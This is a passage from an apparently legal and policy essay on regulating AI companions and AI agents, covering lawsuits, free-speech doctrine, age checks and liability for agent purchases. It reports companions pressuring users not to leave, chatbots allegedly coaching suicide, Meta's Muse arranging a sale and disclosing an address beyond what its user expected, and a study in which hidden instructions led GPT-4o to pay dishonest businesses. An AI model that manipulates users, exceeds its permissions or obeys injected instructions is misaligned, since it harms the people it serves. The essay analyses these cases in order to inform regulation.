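Regulators can also act without a companion law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a proper legal basis, giving users an inadequate privacy notice and having no effective age check. None of these grounds concerned whether an adult should have an AI partner. Yet in the same month as the 2023 order, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika for adults well beyond Italy. Luka had other reasons for concern, so the order may not have been decisive.

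American states are using consumer protection law, which forbids companies from deceiving their customers. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that at least eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in state courts on 14 October, and Iowa also sued that month.

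Much of the complaint is about children, and some of it concerns AI agents that hacked into other companies. The claims relevant to adults are that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves, and that chatbots feign compassion while preying on the vulnerable. The states also say that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for children, which it will keep improving. Many of the allegations may predate August 2026, when the company released a version for teenagers, but that release did nothing to protect adults.

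The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Such a suit avoids several obstacles that stop individual users. A state has not accepted OpenAI's terms, so neither the arbitration clause nor the $100 cap binds it. It also need not show that ChatGPT meets any definition of a companion. Soft paternalism easily justifies legal intervention against deception.

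A settlement could change ChatGPT for adults everywhere without a vote by any legislature. Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, over harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram, committed the company to new safety measures in August 2026. It did not bind Meta's competitors.

### Making companies answer for design

Two proposals would protect adults even when no one has deceived them, and without deciding which relationships are acceptable. Henry Fraser, Jessica Szczuka and Raffaele Ciriello, academics who work on AI and its regulation, argue for a general duty of care, which would require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users.

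Courts have been reluctant to create such a duty for companies that sell something risky to willing adults. Graham Calvert and Harry Kakavas, for example, both sued over their gambling losses and failed. A legislature could create the duty, and it would apply to the company whatever terms of service the user had accepted. The user could still talk to his companion for as long as he liked.

What a duty of care would require depends on which harms are foreseeable. Companies now know that their companions may press users to stay, and that abrupt changes distress people who are attached, so a reasonable company would test how its companion responds to goodbyes and warn users before big changes. It would be much harder to argue that letting someone talk for three hours a night breaches the duty, because researchers have not shown that this is harmful. The duty can grow stricter as the evidence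 improves, but a cautious company may respond by removing whatever might lead to a legal claim, including things that adults value.

An early draft of Britain's Online Safety Act would have made large platforms address content that was legal but harmful to adults. Critics said companies would remove lawful speech to be safe, and in 2022 ministers replaced those duties with tools that let adults filter what they see, but kept the duties to protect children. A duty governing how a companion treats its user, rather than what it may discuss, would be less open to that objection but could still face it.

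The other proposal, from Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, is to treat harmful algorithms in companions as design defects. In most American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unsafe. People who sue over complicated products often struggle to prove that a safer alternative existed. That might be easier in lawsuits over how companions respond to farewells, because plaintiffs could point to Flourish, the app that passed De Freitas and colleagues' audit.

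Proving an injury that product liability covers would be difficult. It covers physical harm and sometimes psychological harm, but American courts generally don't let people use it to recover money they merely wasted, so the widower could not get his $9,000 back this way. Someone who became seriously depressed would have to prove that the companion's design caused it, and even studies of thousands of users can't separate the companion's effect from that of whatever led people to use it. The strongest claims would involve deaths and injuries where a transcript shows what the chatbot said.

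For a product liability claim to succeed, a court also has to accept that a chatbot is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a design-defect claim against Character.AI to proceed in a case about a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, settles the question by treating software as a product. It also counts medically recognised psychological damage as an injury and bars companies from using contracts to escape liability.

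Product liability and a duty of care let adults choose their own AI companions but make some companions more expensive, because companies pass on the cost of insurance and lawsuits. A provider that expected heavy claims might also leave the market.

### The charge of over-regulation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns that state legislation could over-regulate AI companions. Critics of New York's law make similar arguments. CCIA (2026), a computer and communications trade association, argued that S9051B's definitions were vague and subjective, would discourage beneficial AI for young people, and conflicted with the 2025 law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, which is not an industry lobby, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

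This criticism is strongest against the bans on flattery, opinions and remarks about feelings. A chatbot that tells a nervous student her essay is good may be flattering her, or it may be right. Vague rules like these encourage companies to restrict more than the law requires, so adults who haven't proved their age lose more than legislators intended.

This argument is much weaker against narrow rules. A company can tell whether its companion argues with people who say goodbye, and China's rule against this is a few lines long. The research supports such a rule for adults better than it supports most of New York's bans on companion features for minors.

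Critics can also fairly complain that a ban on features ignores how a company uses them. If Flourish remembers from one week to the next that a New Yorker has trouble sleeping, S9051B will require it to check her age. The bill would require the same of PolyBuzz, which did worst in the farewell audit.

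## Do free speech and privacy rights protect a relationship with an AI?

American laws that restrict AI companions must also comply with the First Amendment, which forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. A companion consists almost entirely of words, so a rule about how it behaves is often a rule about what it may say. Adults might also claim a right to be left alone in their private lives, a right that American and European courts recognise in different forms.

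### Are a chatbot's words speech?

The question first came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case about the 14-year-old boy. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss his mother's lawsuit, arguing that the First Amendment protected its characters' output. In May 2025 the judge refused. She wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot) are speech, and that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that they are.

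Conway reasoned that speech must be expressive, so a court has to ask whether anyone is expressing something. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued in a brief that a model assembles text statistically, without human intent, and that copyright law likewise does not protect work that no human created.

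The law professor Eric Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he writes that stringing words together is speech, and that the only sensible question for a court is who is speaking. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, adds that the alternative is worse, because government could then decide which answers an AI may give. This objection is powerful, since a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor if their answers were not speech.

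No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling, because Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. In another case, a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

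If a companion's words are speech, the closest Supreme Court precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do. It didn't matter that players help decide the plot, since readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been doing so since 1969. Scalia also wrote that legislatures cannot create new categories of unprotected speech. California therefore had to prove that violent games directly caused harm, but its studies showed at most a correlation, with very small effects.

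A state that banned romantic AI companions for adults would have similar trouble, because the long-term surveys of companion users also found only weak correlations, and Kirk and colleagues' trial found that a chatbot's warmth made no difference to emotional health.

But unlike the games' dialogue, the companion's replies have no human author. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also argues that chatbots have far weaker protection than social media because they respond to individual users and are not a public square. The public-square point is unconvincing because the First Amendment also covers letters and telephone calls.

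No court appears to have decided yet whether a companion law violates the First Amendment. The nearest ruling came in September 2026, when a federal judge refused a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge gave great weight to the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualised images. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises him for relying on xAI's delay of almost three months before suing. Neither reason has much bearing on companions. The same month, another federal judge blocked Montana's ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements, according to Charles's *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* (2026). But those advertisements carried the messages of human campaigners.

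### Whose speech is it?

Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights. The company that chooses how it talks does have them. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, argues that developers and users both have speech rights in what an AI produces. Users have a fair claim to those rights on apps like Character.AI, where many of them write the characters.

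Companies may hesitate, however, to claim a chatbot's words as their own speech. Goldman suggests that Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive speech partly to avoid admitting that it was a publisher, which could expose it to claims such as defamation. That risk is growing. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue Google over false statements by its AI. A company that claimed "I'm frightened of losing you" as its own protected speech would also find it harder to deny pressuring the widower.

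The users' own right to receive speech avoids this problem. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressee, so it did not matter whether the foreign sender had any. On that reasoning, the widower can have a right to hear his companion even if the companion has no right to speak.

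Conway let Character.AI assert its users' right as listeners, comparing the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a discriminatory age limit on behalf of its young male customers. Goldman is uncomfortable with relying on a listener's right when the listener was allegedly addicted and harmed himself. But an Illinois court that rejected similar claims about the game platform Roblox wrote that protection does not disappear "simply because expression is impactful". A state would need better evidence than strong attachment before it could treat an adult's listening as involuntary.

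### Proving that you are an adult

Courts review some laws on speech more strictly than others. Strict scrutiny normally applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The state must then show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means, and most laws fail this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state's interest need only be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

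In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier test to pass than strict scrutiny, to a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, reasoned that a state may keep children from material that is obscene for them and may use ordinary means to do so, such as asking for proof of age. Under this reasoning, adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid the age check. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content, though she thought the law might pass that test too.

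This reasoning applies only in part to New York's S9051B, which gives every user the restricted version until the company establishes that they are an adult. Its check for sexually explicit content closely resembles the Texas one. But a chatbot's opinion of a film is not obscene for anyone, and under the video-game ruling, a state needs strong evidence before it can keep even violent games from minors. If New York cannot keep a chatbot's opinions from minors, it has no good reason to make adults prove their age to hear them.

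Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, points out that an earlier draft of the law covered only flattery that took priority over users' safety, and that the final version dropped this qualification. The law also covers opinions that users ask for. Both facts help a challenger argue that the law burdens more speech than necessary.

Recent rulings on social media laws give New York some hope. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for California declined to find that state's age-estimation rule unconstitutional on the evidence before it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). In June another appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media, which Techdirt attributes partly to courts applying *Paxton* beyond pornography. But Law360's *Judge* (2026)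 reports that in February a federal judge blocked Virginia's age checks, finding that they burdened both adults' and minors' access to protected speech.

A court could therefore uphold the check for erotic role-play and strike it down for opinions and flattery. The outcome is harder to predict for the rule against using personal details from an earlier session. That rule applies regardless of viewpoint, but it restricts what a companion can say to someone who told it last week that his wife had died.

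Age checks also raise a privacy problem that arose only partly in the Texas case. A pornography site has a record of which videos someone watched, but a companion company may hold years of confessions, and an identity document could link them to a name. In 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that a breach at one of its contractors had exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. New York's privacy rules for age checks therefore make its law easier to defend.

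Some adults may lose access without getting the chance to pass an age check, because a company may block a whole state instead of checking its users. After the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media, Bluesky and Nextdoor said they would block the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). A small AI companion company could do the same in New York.

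### The right to a private life

A constitutional claim might also rest on privacy. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing obscene films, holding that a state may not punish someone merely for having such films at home. Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, it held that this right did not protect a man who sold obscene booklets by post, even to willing adults.

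So *Stanley* would help a man who runs a companion on his own laptop and keeps the transcripts there, but it gives little help to a company such as Luka, which provides a service from its own computers for a monthly fee.

*Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) seems more promising, because it concerned intimacy. Police had entered John Lawrence's flat and arrested him for having sex with another man. The Supreme Court struck down the Texas law against such conduct, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that sex can be one part of a lasting personal bond that adults are free to choose. But he said the case did not involve minors, coercion, public conduct or prostitution, and it did not decide whether the state must formally recognise any relationship.

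American courts have disagreed about whether this freedom protects buying something for private use. In 2007 a federal appeals court upheld Alabama's ban on selling sex toys, accepting public morality as a sufficient reason. A year later another struck down a similar Texas ban, reasoning that people cannot exercise a private right if nobody may sell them what they need. That reasoning would apply equally to a romantic chatbot. But in its 2022 abortion ruling, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects rights it does not mention only if they have deep roots in American history. A claimed right to buy an AI partner would have trouble meeting that test.

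Free speech law protects paid intimacy more than privacy law does. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on obscene commercial telephone messages but struck down the ban on indecent ones, because Congress could not limit adults to what was fit for children. The widower's companion is a private, paid service that communicates in words, so *Sable* is a better precedent for him than *Lawrence*.

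Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Governments may interfere only under a law that is necessary in a democratic society for aims such as protecting health, morals or other people's rights. In *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights said that personal autonomy underlies Article 8 and can cover choices that endanger the person making them. The widower therefore has a more natural claim in Europe than in America, although the court has usually described the right to form relationships as a right to relationships with other human beings.

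Privacy claims are also weaker in Europe when the relationship is commercial. In *M.A. and Others v. France* (2024), sex workers challenged a law that punishes their customers. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the law interfered with their private lives but left the choice to the French parliament, partly because European countries disagree about the subject. The court might allow similar latitude for a ban on commercial romantic chatbots, but a ban on using one at home would be much harder to justify.

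Article 8 can also require governments to protect people from companies. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the court held that Romania had failed to protect a man whose employer read his messages to his brother and his fiancée. European users could rely on that reasoning to demand better protection for their conversations with AI companions.

### The case for leaving adults alone

The libertarian argument does not depend on what judges decide. In *Sex Robots Are Here… and It's OK*, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2025) argues that most adults who talk about sex with a chatbot are indulging a harmless fantasy, much as people did on telephone sex lines. She expects chatbots to replace human partners for only a small minority, because most people want someone who desires them back. Many in that minority will be people who cannot sustain or do not want a human relationship, and if a chatbot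 comforts them, she argues, "we should just let them be".

Her argument about that minority makes a ban hard to defend, because the state would have to explain what such people would gain by losing their companion. She also objects that, under strict rules on sexual content, everyone using a chatbot that is allowed to discuss sex would have to prove their identity.

The prediction that few people will prefer chatbots is less secure, because she made it in 2015, before AI companions could hold a fluent conversation or remember a user's life. But the principle doesn't depend on how many people prefer them, since an adult's choice is still his own when many others make the same one.

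A better reply is that companies can easily exploit the people she wants to leave alone, because those people often have few alternatives. A telephone sex worker could beg only one caller at a time not to hang up, whereas an app can test the same plea on a million users and keep whatever works. Libertarians generally accept laws against fraud, and someone who values free choice should want users to be able to leave. This argument comes close to Mill's view that the law may restrict sellers who encourage drunkenness while leaving drinkers alone. It doesn't justify taking the companion away from a man who understands it and wants it.

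### Rules on words, design and contracts

Rules that ban a companion from saying particular things are the hardest to defend. Forbidding it to give opinions or express affection to an adult would normally trigger strict scrutiny. Advertising is an exception, because courts give less protection to speech that proposes a sale, and none if the speech is misleading. A state could therefore forbid a companion to lie about when an offer ends. Figueroa's proposed ban on hidden promotion would also have a good chance of being upheld.

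Requiring a company to convey a message is also legally risky, unless the message is plainly factual. A notice that the user is talking to software should usually be safe, but a health warning is less so. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that made social media companies tell minors about health effects. A year later the trade association NetChoice sued New York over warnings that, according to Foster (2026) in *NetChoice Sues New York*, would force websites to speak for the state. Because there is so little evidence that companions harm adults, a mandatory warning that they do would be easy to challenge in court.

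Rules on design have a mixed record in court. Conway allowed claims about defects in Character.AI's app, such as missing age checks, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can describe what is wrong with such an app without discussing what it says. In December 2025 a judge blocked an Arkansas law that made social media platforms liable for designs they know to be harmful, finding that it prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). But an appeals court concluded that Florida's limits on "addictive" features for minors were probably content-neutral, which makes them easier to uphold (Eric Goldman, *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*). And in August 2026 a California judge called personalised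 feeds for minors a "mirror" of their own interests, not protected speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026).

The Arkansas ruling suggests that a broad duty of care may be vulnerable in court. A law that regulates a specific feature, regardless of what is said, is easier to defend.

Whether a ban on exit pressure regulates content depends on how it is written. A law that forbids a companion to say it will be lonely regulates a message, but one that requires the conversation to stop when the user says goodbye, as China's does, applies whatever the companion says. *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970) is a good precedent for the second kind of law. The Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail after it had sent an advertisement they found sexually provocative, holding that nobody has a right to press even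 good ideas on an unwilling recipient. The same reasoning would support a lock that users set for themselves, since the company would be following the user's own instructions.

Contract rules survive First Amendment challenges most easily. A right to cancel, a cooling-off period or a limit on liability waivers can apply to a gym as well as to a chatbot, and none of them depends on what the companion says. Rules that stop people from making the contract at all are more vulnerable. Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily* reports that a judge blocked Florida's limits on platforms' contracts with under-16s as part of a First Amendment ruling, although the appeals court later let the state enforce the law. A court would probably treat a ban on selling adults subscriptions to romantic companions as a ban on speech. But a rule giving the widower two weeks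 to return his $9,000 plan would not restrict what his companion could say to him.

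## Should a person be able to hand financial decisions to an AI?

Limits on what an AI agent may do with someone's money mostly regulate payments, so they should face fewer free speech objections than limits on what an AI companion may say. A state that required agents to ask the owner before emptying a savings account would be treating them much as it already treats banks. The state would still need a good reason for the rule, since adults are free to let a careless relative manage their savings.

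### What people can delegate now

OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Users still approve each ChatGPT Wallet purchase, but according to Steele, OpenAI expects them eventually to approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods. ChatGPT can also view a user's bank accounts, but it could not move money when the feature launched in May (Quartz, 2026).

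Meta's rival agent, Muse, launched in September. It books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that every purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card.

Approving an agent's purchases does not cover everything it can commit a person to. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Matt Robb of Toronto was using Meta's AI agent Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace when it agreed a price with a buyer, gave out his address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that Robb had left on a setting that let Muse answer messages, and expected it to ask again before anyone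 visited. The buyer came while Robb was out, waited about 20 minutes and left. Robb lost no money, but he had given Muse broader permission than he realised.

### From operator to observer

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI will change personal finance. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) sorts AI systems by the role they leave to the human.

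| Role of the human | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a task on request | Explains the features of an account |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the user | Compares savings products as the user refines the search |
| Consultant | Takes the lead and asks for guidance | Builds a plan for switching products and asks about preferences |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the user to authorise | Fills in a transfer and waits |
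| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance | Carries out transactions and keeps a log |

Someone who shops through ChatGPT Wallet or Muse is an approver. Some American investors are already observers, because the trading platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents, which trade by criteria the customers set.

Mills commissioned a survey of 5,026 UK adults and found that they were less willing to use AI for their finances the more it did for them. If the service were available now, 36% would use an AI that reviewed their accounts and made recommendations, 30% would use one that acted but asked permission each time, and 20% would use one that acted alone on preset goals. The questions were about hypothetical services, and few respondents had used AI for their finances. Those who had mostly used it to get information.

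About 26% of respondents trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but only around two in five knew what protection they would have if they relied on one. People who follow a chatbot's advice generally cannot take a complaint to an ombudsman, as clients of a regulated British adviser can. A member of one of the FCA's focus groups wondered whether users would be protected after a costly mistake or had "signed this secret waiver". OpenAI's published terms do leave such losses with users.

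Mills argues that agents need bounded, revocable authority. A bounded permission might let an agent spend up to £200 a month on energy and insurance until March, and a revocable one ends when the user withdraws it. A bank would also need a way to check, at the moment of payment, that the permission exists and covers the transaction. Existing rules assume that a customer is present to click "approve", but an agent may act weeks after receiving an instruction.

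Britain has no such system. It keeps no register of AI agents, so a bank cannot tell a customer's agent from an impersonator, and the way to revoke a permission varies by platform. Mills expects banks to respond to unclear liability by making customers confirm every step. That would protect people from runaway agents but remove most of the reason for using one. The FCA's board has not yet decided which of the recommendations to adopt.

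### The nurse's laptop

American law already partly settles who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake. Suppose a nurse gives an agent her debit card details and asks it to buy a refurbished laptop for no more than $600. The agent misreads a listing and buys a new one for $2,600 from an online shop that does not accept returns.

A nurse whose AI shopping agent overspends has probably made a binding contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed it. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The nurse could have sued a human shopper for exceeding her instructions,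 but she can't sue a program.

In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible. This kind of rule also makes it hard for customers to deny responsibility for what their own AI agents do.

The model law contains one protection that no contract can remove. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system can undo the transaction if the system gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they promptly report it and return the goods. This would have helped the nurse if she had mistyped the quantity and ordered eleven laptops on a site with no confirmation page. But her own software made the mistake, and it probably clicked through a confirmation page.

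She could also argue mistake under ordinary contract law, but courts rarely let a person escape a contract over their own mistake unless the other side knew or should have known about it. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered an extreme case in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where a fault on a trading platform led programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and refused to let the platform cancel the trades. A shop that sells a laptop at its advertised price has a much stronger case for holding the buyer to the sale.

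### Why sharing a card counts as authorising the payment

The nurse might next ask her bank for the money. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, limit what Americans lose to unauthorised payments from their bank accounts. Those limits depend heavily on how someone got the card.

| Who made the payment | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| A thief who stole her card, if she tells the bank within two business days of noticing | $50 |
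| The same thief, if she takes longer but reports it within 60 days of her statement | $500 |
| A caller who tricked her into reading out a security code | No more than with the stolen card |
| A relative or agent to whom she gave the card details, and who overspent | Everything they spent before she told the bank to stop |

Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer makes it without authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The official commentary in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* adds that a consumer who gives someone a card, password or code and allows them to make payments with it is "fully liable" even when that person exceeds the authority given.

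The nurse could argue that the rule refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and that her agent is neither. This argument would probably fail. If the company behind the agent holds her card details, she gave them to an organisation. If the agent is just a tool, she made the payment herself. She also received a $2,600 laptop, so she could hardly claim that she got no benefit.

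The rule that customers are responsible for payments made by anyone they give their password to made sense for relatives and colleagues. A bank that receives the right password cannot tell whether the customer or her husband typed it, and she is the one who decided to trust him. Without the rule, a couple could spend freely and then claim that one of them had exceeded the other's permission. An AI agent is a harder case because the customer knows far less about how it will behave than about how her husband will, and because the company that built it may have a record of a spending limit she set, such as $600.

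No agreement may waive a right that the Act gives the consumer, and CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* add that carelessness cannot increase a consumer's liability. Someone who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps the usual limits on her liability if a thief uses it. The bank also has to investigate promptly when she reports an error, whatever its own terms provide. But these rights do not help her with a payment the law considers authorised, so the nurse lost her protection against this payment by sharing her card details with an agent.

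Whether she bears a loss from fraud could depend on how the criminals got the money. If they broke into the agent company's computers, stole her details and used them, the payments would be unauthorised under the bureau's reasoning. If they instead hid instructions on a web page that caused her agent to pay them, the agent she had authorised would have made the payment, and she might have to bear the loss.

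A credit card would give her somewhat more protection. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, explains that cardholders can dispute purchases that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and that the merchant usually bears the cost. The nurse could refuse delivery and try to dispute the charge. Wire transfers protect her less than either kind of card, because a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure can generally hold her to even an unauthorised payment.

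Goodwin regards the liability of the company behind the agent as the unsettled part of the law, since a court would have to look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs, recheck a bag and make her connection. She never said she needed enough time to connect, but any human travel agent would have assumed it. Even if a court agreed with her, OpenAI's cap on liability might limit what she could recover from the company.

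British law has a similar gap. Payment companies normally bear the loss from unauthorised transactions, but Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* points out that a user who gives an agent £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single purchase. The law firm suggests asking first whether the user authorised the agent, and then whether the particular payment fell within the limits. The company deploying the agent might have to take some responsibility for whether it did.

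Who bears the loss from an AI agent's purchase should probably depend on what the user told the agent to do. If a user set a limit of $600 and her agent spent $2,600, the provider should repay the excess, regardless of its terms, because only the provider could have made the limit work. If she asked for "a good laptop" and dislikes the one she got, she should bear the loss. Goodwin warns that customers who regret a purchase have a reason to blame the agent, so providers would need to keep a record of each instruction. Some providers would also ask for confirmation more often or charge more, but users would know they'd be repaid if an agent exceeded their limit.

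### How well agents buy and bargain

Whether delegation is wise also depends on how good the agents are. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where 100 agents acting for customers dealt with 300 acting for businesses. The best models chose almost ideally when the search results were good, but did worse as the number of options grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

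The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents, for example by hiding instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, while GPT-4o sent all its payments to the dishonest businesses. Both models are now out of date and newer ones may do much better, but the test shows how much a customer's safety can depend on which model acts for them.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for real money on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained with one another on their own. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals each, and their agents got a few dollars more for the same items, which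 sold for about $20 on average. But both groups rated their deals about equally fair.

The participants worked for the company that makes Claude, and the stakes were low. Still, the result weakens the argument that customers can protect themselves by switching to a better agent, because the employees with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they were getting worse prices. If providers charged more for better agents, richer people would also tend to have them.

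### Rules that already override investors

The European Union's main law on investment services protects customers more when they hand over decisions than when they make their own. If a customer picks a complex product himself, the firm must check whether he has the knowledge to understand it and warn him if he does not, but he may still buy it. A firm that manages his portfolio must also find out what he can afford to lose, and may not make trades that are unsuitable for him. The firm remains fully responsible for judging whether trades are suitable, even if it uses an automated system.

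American brokers who recommend an investment to an ordinary customer must act in that customer's best interest, and federal securities law voids any agreement to waive this duty. These protections fit soft paternalism well because someone who relies on another's judgement hasn't examined each decision, so his original consent is weak evidence that he would have agreed to a particular trade.

AI agents could easily fall into gaps between these rules. Suppose a retired teacher connects a general-purpose agent to a trading account, and it puts half his savings into a risky fund. The platform could argue that it only carried out an order, and the AI company could argue that it never offered investment advice. Neither would have asked how much he could afford to lose. Mills notes that general-purpose tools can shape financial decisions from outside the FCA's remit, and recommends that the regulator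 secure and adapt the boundaries of that remit. A company that sells an agent to manage investments should owe the same duty as a human portfolio manager, since the customer relies on it in the same way.

European regulators went further with contracts for difference, which are bets on the price of something the customer never owns. Customers put down a small deposit and gain or lose as if they had bought the full amount bet on. National regulators had found that between 74% and 89% of ordinary customers' accounts lost money. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority capped the bets at 30 times the deposit for major currencies, five times for individual shares and twice for cryptocurrencies. National regulators later made similar caps permanent.

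With leverage capped at 30 times, a deposit of €1,000 controls €30,000 of currency, so a fall of 3.3% wipes out the deposit. Before the cap, some firms offered leverage of 200 times or more, at which a fall of 0.5% was enough to wipe it out. Firms must also start closing a customer's positions once the account falls to half the required deposit, and customers cannot lose more than the money in their account. Ordinary customers cannot waive these protections, however well they understand the product. They can avoid the caps only by qualifying as professionals, which generally means meeting two of three tests based on trading history, wealth and work in finance.

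The cap is hard paternalism toward people who understood the odds and wanted bigger bets, but it is easier to defend because customers can still speculate and can still lose their whole deposit. It also works equally well whether the customer or an agent places the bet, because the broker enforcing it does not need to know which of them is trading or judge how good the agent is.

Cooling-off rules are less suited to purchases made by AI agents. European consumers can return most things they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason, and no contract can take that right away. The right does not cover investments whose price moves with the market, because buyers could wait and return the ones that fell. For cryptocurrency, Britain instead makes people wait 24 hours before their first investment with a firm. That delay helps with an agent's purchase only if the person reviews it before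 the wait ends.

### What a person can give up under Article 22

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a computer refusing someone a mortgage. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to a German credit agency's automated scores when lenders rely heavily on them.

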